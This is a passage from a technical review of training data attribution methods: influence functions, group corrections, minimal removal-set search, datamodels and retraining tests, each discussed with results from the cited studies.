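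None of this explains why the rankings were so good, because the factor could be large for one group and small for another. Koh and colleagues constructed cases where that happens. In one, they took 120 artificial training points in 60 dimensions, picked the pairs whose removal most changed the direction of the shift, and chose a test point that would expose the change. The summed scores and the Newton estimates were then almost unrelated, and some had opposite signs. They left open why the summed scores rank groups better on real data, and whether this also holds for neural networks.

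Part of the high correlation may come from mixing groups of very different sizes. Removing a quarter of the data usually changes a model more than removing 0.25% of it. Even a crude score can reflect that difference, but choosing between clusters of similar size is harder.

### Correcting the size of the shift

The simplest correction is to rescale each score before summing. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) replaces each example's score with its own Newton step, which in logistic regression means dividing the score by 1 − v. A group's score is still the sum of its examples' scores, so ranking groups takes little extra work.

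They tested this on logistic regressions for images, text and sound, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled sums were close to the results of retraining, while the plain sums were usually too small. The difference was greatest when the model had many features relative to the number of examples. The two methods agreed when data was plentiful or the penalty on large parameters was strong. In another test, they added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set. The plain score understated how much removing that copy would change the prediction for the image, and the rescaled score came much closer.

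Rescaling estimates the effect of removing each example as if the rest of the group stayed. For the 3 and the 10 it gives −1.67, the sum of the true individual effects, but the true effect of removing both is −2.5. The theorem that supports the method assumes that different examples contribute curvature in mostly different directions. This assumption fits clusters poorly because their members are grouped by similarity.

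Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the errors grow in a simple case, a logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs. If the model has d parameters, and both d and k are far smaller than √n, then for an average random group, up to logarithmic factors:

error of the Newton step ∝ kd / n²

gap between the Newton step and the plain sum ∝ (k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n²

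With ten examples removed and 1,000 parameters, the second expression is about ten times the first, so nearly all of the plain sum's error comes from the missing curvature. The advantage of including the curvature disappears for the worst possible group when k exceeds d, because both quantities then grow as k²/n². These results don't cover language models, which have far more parameters than √n. Rubinstein and Hopkins do expect similar scaling beyond the case they analysed.

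Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct the group as a whole. They treat the retrained parameters as a function of the weight on the group and keep the second-order term as well as the first. With removal signs, and with H(S) for the average curvature of the group's members, their estimate is

Δ ≈ [n/(n − k)] [I − (k/(n − k)) (I − H⁻¹ H(S))] × (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

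The first factor is the one from the four-number example. The middle bracket adjusts for any difference between the group's curvature and the average, and has no effect when the two are equal. The last part is the ordinary summed prediction.

These are the first terms of a series for the Newton step, so the second-order estimate approximates that step well when the group contributes a modest share of the curvature. Suppose the group's members have three times the average curvature in some direction. If they make up 10% of the data, the Newton step multiplies the sum by 1.43 in that direction and the second-order estimate multiplies it by 1.36. If they make up 30%, the multipliers are 10 and 2.65.

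Basu and colleagues tested logistic regressions on artificial data and MNIST digits, mainly measuring effects on a misclassified test example. They compared groups of the same size, which is a stricter test than mixing sizes. When they removed half of the MNIST training set, the second-order estimate improved the correlation with retraining results by over 55%. For groups drawn from one class, it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every size. The gain was small for small random groups, whose removal barely changes the model.

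The method did not carry over to neural networks. In a network with two hidden layers, both the plain sums and the second-order estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. The second-order estimates were only marginally better.

### Correcting the response of the target

The target's curvature adds a second error, as it did when only the 10 was removed. Removing the 3 and the 10 raises the loss on a new observation of 5 by 5.625, but a linear estimate based on the correct shift of −2.5 gives a rise of only 2.5.

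Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the ordinary summed shift but add the curvature of the target, written H(φ):

change in φ ≈ (1/n) ∇φᵀ u + (1/(2n²)) uᵀ H(φ) u

Here u is the sum of uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ over the group. Multiplying out the second term gives one contribution for every pair of members a and b, including each member paired with itself:

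κ(a, b) = uₐᵀ H(φ) u_b

If the target is a loss that curves upwards, κ is positive for two examples that shift the model in similar directions. Suppose two nearly identical documents each help a model give a certain answer. Removing either one raises the loss on that answer a little, and removing both raises it by more than the two separate increases combined. For k near-duplicates, the first term grows in proportion to k and the pair term in proportion to k². When removing the group would lower the loss, the pair term reduces the predicted improvement.

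In a two-class logistic regression, κ is usually positive for examples with similar inputs and the same label, and negative if the labels differ. Heo and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, where the most negative values came from similar-looking images of different classes.

The four-number example separates the two kinds of correction. The table gives each method's prediction for removing the 3 and the 10:

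| Method | Shift in the mean | Rise in the loss on 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed scores | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| Rescaled scores | −1.67 | 1.67 |
| Second-order shift | −2.50 | 2.50 |
| Interaction-aware | −1.25 | 2.03 |
| Second-order shift with the target's curvature | −2.50 | 5.63 |
| Actual retraining | −2.50 | 5.63 |

Heo and colleagues tested their estimate against retraining from scratch, deliberately removing groups of similar examples. They used six combinations of data set and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. The rank correlation between the plain sums and the retraining results was strong on MNIST but almost zero on the harder combinations. Adding the pair term gave the best result in all six, improving the correlation by up to 0.67.

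Combining it with the correction from Basu and colleagues, which should help, judging by the table, either made little difference or substantially lowered the correlation. Heo and colleagues argue that in a neural network the retrained parameters need not change smoothly as the group's weight changes, so a second-order expansion in that weight is unstable. The loss on a test example is a smooth function of the parameters, so expanding the loss is safer.

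They also used the pair term to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The average result over seven tasks was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 57.3 for the examples with the best individual scores, presumably because those examples were too similar. This is good evidence that interactions matter in a large model, but it concerns adding data, and the largest model in the removal experiments was ResNet-9. Any error in the inverse Hessian also carries over into the method's results.

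### Members that cancel

A summed score can hide differences between the members of a cluster. Choi and colleagues show this by calculating a separate prediction for each member, which is where the influence formula would put the parameters if the whole group consisted of copies of that member. In the example of the 3 and the 10, removing two copies of the 3 is predicted to shift the mean by +0.5, and removing two copies of the 10 by −3. The average of these shifts is −1.25, the same as the summed prediction. In general, the sum gives the average of the members' predictions but not how widely they vary.

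To measure the scatter for one target quantity, they use half the variance of the members' influence scores:

B(S) = ½ × variance of ∇φᵀ G⁻¹ gᵢ over the members of S

where G is the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. They call this projected Bregman information. It takes almost no work to compute if the scores already exist.

They tested whether a large scatter predicts a large error, using a logistic regression on pictures of dogs and fish, a small network on MNIST and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For random groups of 1% of the training data, the median rank correlation between the scatter and the squared error was 0.87, 0.70 and 0.53 respectively. The correlation fell steadily as the groups grew, to 0.14, 0.12 and 0.15 at 50%. One likely reason is that large random groups all have about the same scatter, so it can't be used to tell which groups will have larger errors.

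Summed scores can also be inaccurate when the scatter is small, because scatter detects members that cancel each other but not members that duplicate each other. A cluster of identical documents has a scatter of zero, but its factor 1/(1 − kv) can be very large.

Choi and colleagues also use the disagreement to improve the estimate. They split the group into parts by gradient, compute each part's contribution to the predicted shift, and let each contribution have its own weight:

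Δ = α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + …

With every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary sum. They choose the weights that minimise

½ Δᵀ [G − (1/n) Σ Cᵢ] Δ − (1/n) Δᵀ Σ gᵢ

where Cᵢ is the Gauss-Newton curvature of example i. Without the restriction to a few directions, the minimum would be a Newton step. With one part and the four numbers, the best weight is 2, which turns −1.25 into the correct −2.5.

The table gives the median R² for predicted changes in loss, which, unlike a rank correlation, penalises predictions of the wrong size:

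| Model and share removed | Plain sum | One weight | Two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| MNIST network, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The parts of a group can be very unequal in size, but the smaller part can still contribute a good deal to the group's estimated effect. In the MNIST group described earlier, whose two parts had opposite effects on several digits, one part had 5,997 images and the other had three. When Choi and colleagues left the smaller part of each of the 100 MNIST groups out of the prediction, the median R² across the test images fell from 0.995 to 0.636.

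These results look much better than those of Basu and colleagues for neural networks, mainly because Choi and colleagues measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response, which stays close to the trained model, and not against retraining. By that standard, even the plain sums had rank correlations above 0.98. Choi and colleagues also used random groups, which rarely contained all the copies of anything.

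### Using a summed score

Summed scores can accurately predict the effect of removing a small random group. In short training runs, MAGIC, which sums its scores, predicted the effects of random 1% removals almost perfectly. Much of the error that other methods make in neural networks comes from the individual scores rather than from adding them up. Addition becomes a serious source of error when a group is large or its members are similar, as in a cluster chosen for removal.

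A high sum is therefore a reasonable reason to test a cluster, especially if it is higher than the sums for clusters of similar size. A sum near zero is weak evidence for dismissing a cluster until someone has checked whether large positive and negative scores cancel. In a convex model, the sum often underestimates how much removing the cluster would raise the loss. In a neural network, even treating the sum as an underestimate is unsafe, since it may have little relation to what happens after retraining.

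A summed score also cannot establish that removing a cluster will push a behaviour below a chosen level. The scores describe a model trained on the complete data, including every duplicate and alternative source. If either of two clusters is enough to teach a capability, both may have low scores, and removing only one may change almost nothing. Retraining without both is the only direct way to find out whether the capability depends on them. The effect of removing one example can likewise depend on which others remain, which complicates any search that picks examples one at a time.

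## Searching for the smallest set to remove

Summed influence scores estimate the effect of removing a cluster that someone has already picked. A developer who wants to suppress a behaviour must also choose which cluster to remove, and wants it to be small so that the model's other capabilities suffer as little as possible.

### Two forms of the problem

Let φ(S) be the strength of a behaviour in a model trained on everything except the set S. Training is partly random, so φ(S) should be an average over several runs. The search can start from a size k or from a level c:

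Given k, find the set S of at most k examples with the lowest φ(S)

Given c, find the smallest set S with φ(S) ≤ c

A minimal removal set for a given level c is the smallest set S for which φ(S) drops to c. If we could solve the problem for every size k, we could find a minimal removal set by increasing k until φ(S) drops to c. There may be more than one. For example, if a behaviour depends on two documents together, removing either one is enough.

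Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, studied both forms for economists, who want to know whether a few data points drive a study's conclusion. In a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 observations, a single observation determined whether the loans seemed to raise or lower household profit. Other results held after the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. The difference depended on the size of the estimated effect relative to the noise in the data, so a small removal could overturn a weak effect even in a very large data set. A behaviour just above the level c is presumably also much easier to suppress than a strong one.

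### Why exact search is infeasible

The obvious method is to retrain once for each possible set, leaving that set out. Broderick and colleagues give the example of 400 data points, which contain more than a billion sets of four. If each analysis took one second, trying them all would take over 33 years. Searching over clusters instead of examples reduces the number of sets, but there are still 166 million ways to choose three clusters out of 1,000, and each choice would need its own training run.

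A better algorithm might not have to try every set, but even for linear regression there are limits to how fast it could be. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) studied how few samples one must remove to change the sign of one coefficient, allowing fractions of a sample to be removed. With n samples and d variables, their exact algorithm takes time n^O(d³), which is impractical for more than a few variables. They also proved that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no exact algorithm can run in time n^o(d), so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to the number of variables. The hypothesis is a widely believed conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time.

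Price, Silwal and Zhou (2022), in *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization*, studied the related problem of choosing k data points to ignore so that a linear model fits the rest as closely as possible. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Getting within any fixed multiple of the best possible error is also NP-hard, even if the method may ignore twice as many points. Both results concern the worst case, so a method could still usually do well.

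They also leave room for exceptions. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, found a fast exact method for a single regression coefficient, once the influence of the other variables has been subtracted. Removing a set S lowers the coefficient by exactly

W(S) / G(S)

where W(S) is the sum of the removed examples' scores and G(S) is the total curvature of the examples that remain. An example can therefore belong in the best set because its score is high or because it supplies a lot of curvature. The method starts with a guess η for the largest possible effect, ranks the examples by their score plus η times their curvature, and takes the top k. The true effect of removing those k becomes the next guess, and the method stops when the set no longer changes.

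Suppose the total curvature is 10 and k is 1. Example A has a score of 3 and a curvature of 1, and example B has a score of 2 and a curvature of 6. With η = 0, A ranks first, and removing it has an effect of 3/9 = 0.33. With η = 0.33, A's value is 3.33 and B's is 4, so B ranks first. Removing B has an effect of 2/4 = 0.5, and B still ranks first in the next round. The method works because the effect is a ratio of two sums, which it is not for a neural network.

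### Ranking the examples once

In all other cases, researchers have to approximate the smallest set. Broderick and colleagues compute every example's influence score on the full data and sort the examples by how much removing them should help. They then add up the predicted effects in that order until the total reaches the desired change or no helpful examples are left. This takes one fitted model and a sort. Rerunning the analysis without the selected examples shows whether the change happens.

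Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, independently arrived at nearly the same algorithm for flipping a single prediction of a text classifier. Their target quantity is the predicted probability for one test example, and the search succeeds when the summed scores carry it across the classification threshold. They also improved on it with a version that tries to shrink the set:

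1. Find a candidate set by ranking and summing.
2. Update the parameters with one Newton step, as if the candidate set were gone.
3. Recompute the scores of its members at the new parameters.
4. Look for a smaller set among them that would still flip the prediction, and repeat until there is none.

This took only 2.3 passes on average. The table shows results for logistic regressions that used BERT's representations of the text as inputs. The set sizes are averages over the predictions for which the search found a set, and the last two columns are shares of all test examples.

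| Task | Set size, ranking once | Set size after shrinking | Search found a set | Prediction flipped on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 484 | 303 | 79% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 484 | 135 | 9% | 8% |
| Emotions | 524 | 327 | 83% | 71% |
| Hate speech | 546 | 239 | 53% | 44% |
| Tweet sentiment | 858 | 569 | 90% | 68% |

When the search found a set, retraining confirmed it between 76% and 91% of the time. That is a good record, but these are convex models, for which influence functions work best. The essay grades also show that the search can often fail to find a set. One may still exist, because the search considers only the sets that its own ranking produces. Shrinking can't help in these cases because it needs a candidate set to start from.

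### Ranking again after each removal

A search that ranks the data only once can miss a set that meets its goal. Suppose we want to lower the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 from 4 to at most 1.5 by removing numbers. On the full data, only the 10 has a score that predicts a lower mean after removal, so the search removes it and stops at a mean of 2.

An adaptive search removes the 10, recalculates the mean as 2, and scores the remaining numbers again. The 3 is now above the mean, and its predicted shift is −0.33. Removing it brings the mean to exactly 1.5. No single removal lowers the mean that far, so the 3 and the 10 together are a minimal removal set. The original scores ranked the 3 just behind the 10, so removing the top two numbers would also have given the correct pair. But the 3's original predicted shift was positive, meaning that its removal was expected to raise the mean.

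Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that one-time rankings can fail in linear regression for three reasons. Influence scores ignore leverage, so they can put the wrong example first even when only one is to go. Exact leave-one-out effects fix that, but two examples that each have a large effect can partly cancel, so that removing both does less than removing one. Finally, copies amplify each other. If there are c copies of an example, each with leverage h, then removing all of them has

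c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For three copies with a leverage of 0.3, the factor is 21. A cluster of similar examples can therefore be the best set to remove even though none of its members ranks near the top.

Adaptive search handles cancellation because it scores each example given those already removed. Hu and colleagues proved this for pairs, provided the best pair includes the single most influential example. They also compared the two kinds of search on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network for MNIST. On average, adaptive search found sets with a larger effect at every size they tried.

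An adaptive search does not deal with amplification. Suppose a behaviour has a strength of 10. Either of two near-identical documents is enough to produce 8 of this, and a third document produces the other 2. If the search may remove two documents, it should remove the near-identical pair, which lowers the strength to 2. But removing either one alone changes nothing, so an adaptive search removes the third document first. The strength falls to 8, and no second removal lowers it further. The best single document isn't in the best pair, and a search that never puts documents back can't undo that first choice. Konrad and Kuschnig show the same problem in a regression on five points, where the most influential point isn't in the best set of three.

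In practice, such failures may be less common than the theory suggests. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested search methods on regressions in which dropping at most 1% of the data reverses the slope. They built three artificial data sets, each with 1,000 ordinary points and a few outliers:

| Outliers | Slope with them | Slope without them | Ranking once by influence score | Ranking once by exact individual effect | Re-ranking by exact individual effect |
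|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme point | about 1 | about −1 | Fails | Works | Works |
| Ten points with the same trend as the rest, but shifted | 0.52 | −0.99 | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Ten points, where the rest barely vary in the input | 7.40 | −1.04 | Fails | Fails | Works |

The extreme point goes undetected because it pulls the line almost exactly onto itself. The model then fits it nearly perfectly, so its influence score is close to zero. In the other two data sets, removing one outlier hardly moves the line while the other nine remain, so both one-time rankings pick a mixture of outliers and ordinary points.

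Re-ranking by exact individual effects was the only method that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests, including those on real data. They could make it fail only with deliberately constructed data. However, exact individual effects are quick to compute only in linear regression. With a language model, the search would have to re-rank by influence scores, and that version also misses the single extreme point. Removing 1,000 documents one at a time, with full retraining after each removal, would take 1,000 training runs. Removing documents in batches, or replacing retraining with an approximate update, would make the search feasible but less adaptive.

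### Learning from many retrained models

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a different random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For every test image they recorded each model's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a linear predictor, called a datamodel, to these results:

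predicted margin after training on T = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over the images i in T

The weight wᵢ measures how much including training image i tends to raise the margin. A penalty in the fit pushes most of the weights to zero. The same 300,000 models serve for every test image. Each model took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor.

A linear predictor makes it easy to choose which k images to remove, because its best set is always the k with the largest weights. In that sense it is another one-time ranking. But its weights come from models trained on half of the data, so they reflect more than the effect of deleting one image from an otherwise complete set. Across many removed sets, chosen in different ways, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in the margin was 0.98.

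Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to estimate minimal removal sets for 300 random test images. They wanted each removal to bring the average margin below zero, so that models trained without the set would on average misclassify the image. For each test image, they removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 training images and trained 20 models each time. They interpolated between these results to estimate how many images must be removed for the average margin to reach zero.

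When they removed sets of the estimated size and retrained, only 67% of the test images were misclassified. They therefore enlarged every set by 20%, which raised the figure to 92%, and reported the larger sizes. For about half of the test images, the set contained 250 training images or fewer, about 0.5% of the data (the paper's introduction gives a figure below 200), and for a fifth it contained fewer than 40.

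These removals are very small for a neural network, but each changes only one prediction and leaves the other training images of the same class in place. Suppressing recognition of a whole class would be a different task.

Mislabelling a set of training images can do more damage than removing it. For half of the test images, 35 wrong labels were enough to flip the prediction. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) similarly found that relabelling less than 2% of the training data could usually flip a logistic regression's prediction. Retraining confirmed between 51% and 87% of their sets, depending on the task. A developer may therefore need to change less data by adding corrective examples than by deleting existing ones.

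### When any one of 100 documents is enough

Suppose a training set contains 100 copies of a document, and any one of them is enough to teach a behaviour. Each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, because the other 99 still teach the behaviour. The minimal removal set contains all 100 copies, even though the smallest sufficient set, meaning the smallest set that produces the behaviour when a model trains on it alone, contains only one.

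The smallest set sufficient to teach a behaviour can also be larger than the smallest set whose removal suppresses it. If a behaviour requires two documents together, the smallest sufficient set contains both, but removing either one suppresses the behaviour. Finding a small sufficient set therefore doesn't show how much data must be removed. Kowal and colleagues found a sufficient set when they trained on only the most harmful tenth or fifth of their data and got a malicious model.

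Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse a general version of the duplicates example. Their training data fall into groups of interchangeable examples, and a model can learn as much from one example in a group as from the whole group. If every group has at least two members, the leave-one-out effect of every example is zero, so ranking by that effect cannot distinguish between examples.

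Shapley values are a common alternative. An example's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when examples join the training set one by one in random order. Each of the 100 duplicates has a one in 100 chance of coming before the others, so each gets a hundredth of the credit. Their shares now add up to the correct total, but the ranking is still misleading, because a document that is the only source of an equally strong behaviour gets full credit and ranks far above the duplicates. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows this pattern for a small network trained on a few clustered points. The only point without neighbours had the highest Shapley value, and points in larger clusters had lower ones.

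Adaptive search is very good at finding sufficient sets, but it doesn't help with the duplicates. In Bai and Zhi's model, each new group adds something to a sufficient set, so an adaptive search picks one example from each. With ten groups and ten picks, their adaptive method covered 9.7 groups on average, while a ranking by Shapley values covered 6.0. Heo and colleagues saw a related effect on MNIST, where a network trained on the images with the best individual scores did worse than one trained on random images. But in a search for a removal set, deleting duplicates has no effect until the last of the 100 is gone, so the earlier deletions don't show whether the search is making progress.

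Datamodels can in principle detect such a group, but only if some of the training subsets contain none of its members. The chance that a random half of the data lacks all 100 duplicates is less than one in 10³⁰. For a random tenth, it is about one in 38,000. Ilyas and colleagues also trained 1.5 million models on random tenths of CIFAR-10, and about 40 of those subsets would have lacked every member of a group of 100. For this reason, they recommend smaller subsets when large groups of examples drive a prediction. However, small subsets make it harder to pick out the few images that matter for an unusual case.

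It is easier to find the duplicates before the search begins. If a text search or a clustering method puts all 100 in one cluster, retraining once without that cluster shows their joint effect. This works only if the cluster is complete, since one missed duplicate would preserve the behaviour.

### Why successful retraining gives only an upper bound

If a model retrained without 300 documents no longer shows a behaviour, the smallest removal set has at most 300 members, and possibly far fewer. Proving that 300 is the minimum would require showing that every set of 299 fails, and there are far too many to try. A failed removal rules out the set that was removed. If removing more data never strengthens the behaviour, it also rules out every subset of that set.

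The size of the set found can depend heavily on the ranking. Ilyas and colleagues ran the same search on CIFAR-10 with datamodels and with other rankings, including influence functions and the similarity of the model's internal representations. With the best of the other rankings, getting a fifth of the test images misclassified seemed to require removing over 600 training images for each, but with datamodels it took fewer than 40. Using only the other rankings would have made these predictions look much more robust than they are.

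For linear regression, it is sometimes possible to prove a lower bound on the size of the smallest removal as well. Moitra and Rohatgi regressed Boston house prices on every pair of features in a standard data set. For most pairs, they determined the smallest removal that changes a coefficient's sign to within a factor of two. Some conclusions would have held even with as much as half the data removed. In other cases, their upper bound was as little as a third of the one from an adaptive search. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023), Freund and Hopkins had good results looking for small sets with standard optimisation software, but proving that none exists remained a serious bottleneck with three or more variables. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) gives a more general guarantee that the fitted coefficients stay stable when a tiny share of the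 data is removed, however many variables there are, though a coefficient close to zero can still change sign.

None of these proofs applies to neural networks. This may not matter much to a developer who only wants to suppress a behaviour, since a set of 300 documents that works is useful even if 200 would have been enough. It matters more when someone uses a failed search to argue that a capability must be spread across a lot of data.

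Sufficient sets offer one way to test that argument by retraining. Suppose a developer finds five non-overlapping sets of documents, each of which produces the behaviour on its own. If adding other data never suppresses the behaviour, a successful removal must take at least one document from each set, because any set left whole would still produce it. The minimal removal set then has at least five members, and deleting only one of the five sets won't suppress the behaviour. But adding data sometimes does suppress a behaviour. In the experiments by Murray and colleagues, adding questions about real inventions made a model less likely to reject true statements.

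## Testing the selected data by retraining

However researchers choose the data to remove, they can only predict the effect until they train a model without that data. In a retraining test, they train one model without the selected data and another without a random set of the same size, then compare the two.

### What to compare the removal with

Removing a random set of examples shows how much damage comes from having less data. The random set has to match the selected set in more than the number of examples. If the selected sentences average 40 words and the random ones average 20, removing the selected set takes away twice as much text, and could do more damage for that reason alone. Dai and colleagues, who tested influence scores on English grammar, therefore matched each selected sentence by length and word frequency. They took the ten unused sentences of the same length whose words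 were closest to it in average frequency, and drew one at random.

Word matching is another useful comparison because it takes little computation. If removing the documents that BM25 ranks highest does as much damage as removing those with the highest influence scores, nobody needs to compute gradients. Yu and colleagues note that in earlier comparisons BM25 did better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. BM25 seems to do well on facts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compared several methods by retraining from scratch without the examples each had selected. For a factual query, BM25 also found a relevant example, probably because the model's answer shared many words with its training text.

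The test should use queries that played no part in selecting the data. It should also measure abilities that the removal was meant to spare, to check whether the model has become worse at everything. When the models are compared could matter too, because a model trained on less data takes fewer steps in each pass. Dai and colleagues compared models after the same number of passes, at the end of training, and at the point where each model did best on validation data. They found nearly the same result each time, but they had removed only about 2.5% of the data.

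### Randomness between runs

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing data changes the distribution, so comparing a single model trained before the removal with a single model trained after it reveals little about a small effect. They trained a small network on a data set about concrete and used a trajectory method to predict its output after removing single examples. The predictions had almost no correlation with the outputs of individual retrained models, but the correlation rose as they averaged over more random seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds. The leave-one-out effects were real and predictable, but much smaller than the differences between runs.

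A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many runs a test needs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the target quantity between runs and d the true average effect of the removal. With n independent runs on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

σ √(2/n)

The effect d is at least twice its standard error if the number of runs on each side, n, is at least 8(σ/d)². An effect as large as σ requires 8 runs on each side, and an effect a tenth as large requires 800. This favours removing whole clusters, since larger effects need fewer runs to detect.

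Researchers can also give both models the same starting parameters and the same order of data. If the results of such paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

σ √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

The benefit of pairing depends on how similar the paired runs remain, and removing data changes every later batch. Dai and colleagues paired their runs. In one test of agreement between words such as "this" and the noun that follows, the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with about 1.2 expected from independent runs. In a test of words such as "ever" after a negation, the figures were 6.8 and 5.8, so pairing didn't seem to help. These estimates are rough because there were only five pairs.

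Fixing only one source of randomness does little to reduce the variation in loss between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters five times in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Fixing either one therefore left about 90% of the spread.

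Differences between runs can be larger than the effects researchers report. BLiMP is a standard grammar test in which a model must give the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability than the incorrect one. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measured how an extra stage of training on synthetic data changed BLiMP scores. Across three seeds, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the scores without the extra stage varied by 1.6 points. In fine-tuning experiments, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar people usually quote, which doesn't include that variation.

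Influence scores also vary with this randomness. In *f-INE* (2025), one training example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when a different shuffle put it later. A set chosen using a single model's scores may therefore partly reflect the randomness of that model's training run. Averaging scores over several models should help, as should repeating the whole selection for each model.

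An average effect can also hide differences between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal barely changed a model's average prediction across runs but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. When they ranked random subsets of MNIST by their effect on the average and by their effect on the variance, the top tenths of the two rankings shared only 11% of their members. A developer releases one model, so a removal that suppresses a harmful behaviour on average may be inadequate if the behaviour survives in one run out of ten.

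The same paper explains why influence functions might predict average effects even though neural networks violate the convexity assumption. Its theorem assumes that stochastic gradient descent, with a gradually shrinking learning rate, settles at a local minimum, and that some further technical conditions hold. The exact effect of reweighting an example, tracked through the whole training run, then converges to the influence-function estimate plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. On the concrete data, the exact effects and the estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Developers usually stop training language models long before they settle, so the theorem gives less support for using influence functions on them.

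### Recovering data with a known property

If researchers know which examples taught a model something, they can check whether influence scores find them. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for grammar and facts in three steps:

1. They used a filter to separate the training sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern, from the rest.
2. They trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that had the property.
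3. They took the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

The table gives the results for grammar in the largest models, which had 356 million parameters and were trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The last three columns show the share of the top ten sentences that had the pattern.

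| Pattern | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns. For facts, TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC, but at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26%.

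BM25 scored 100% on "The boy hurt himself", because every sentence with this pattern contains a word such as "himself". It matched the best influence method on "Which girls ran?" but did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. Word matching is hard to beat when a single word marks the relevant data, but the data behind a harmful capability seldom has such a word.

Some of the apparent mistakes in the top ten may not be mistakes. Sindlinger and colleagues found that many of the sentences without the full pattern had part of it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. The filters also made errors. When the researchers checked 100 candidate sentences for the "Which girls ran?" pattern by hand,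 they found that the filter's precision and recall were both 62%, so it had mislabelled some of the data the influence scores were meant to find.

### Facts that survive filtering

Withholding the data for facts had surprisingly little effect. For every fact that the full Wikipedia model had learned, Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the sentences that mentioned both things the fact connects. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that one appeared in 30,000 or more sentences. Deleting every mention of something as common as France would have changed the corpus too much. In total, they removed 2.3 million sentences, or 1.2% of the corpus. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts that the corpus supported fell from 20.5% to 17.3%.

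The full model answered correctly on 659 of those facts, and the filtered model still did so on 398 of them, or 60%. A model can sometimes guess a fact from related ones or from how common each answer is, and the filter probably missed some sentences that used unusual names. The filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the loss of competing answers. Without Warsaw in the training data, for instance, the model can correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

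The 158 gains could also be due to chance, because the two models shared their starting parameters but saw the data in different orders, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each only once. Some of the 261 losses could then be due to chance as well, in which case the filter did even less than the fall in accuracy suggests. These chance losses would also lower the precision figures for facts, because the researchers would have been searching for the source of differences that the removed sentences had not caused.

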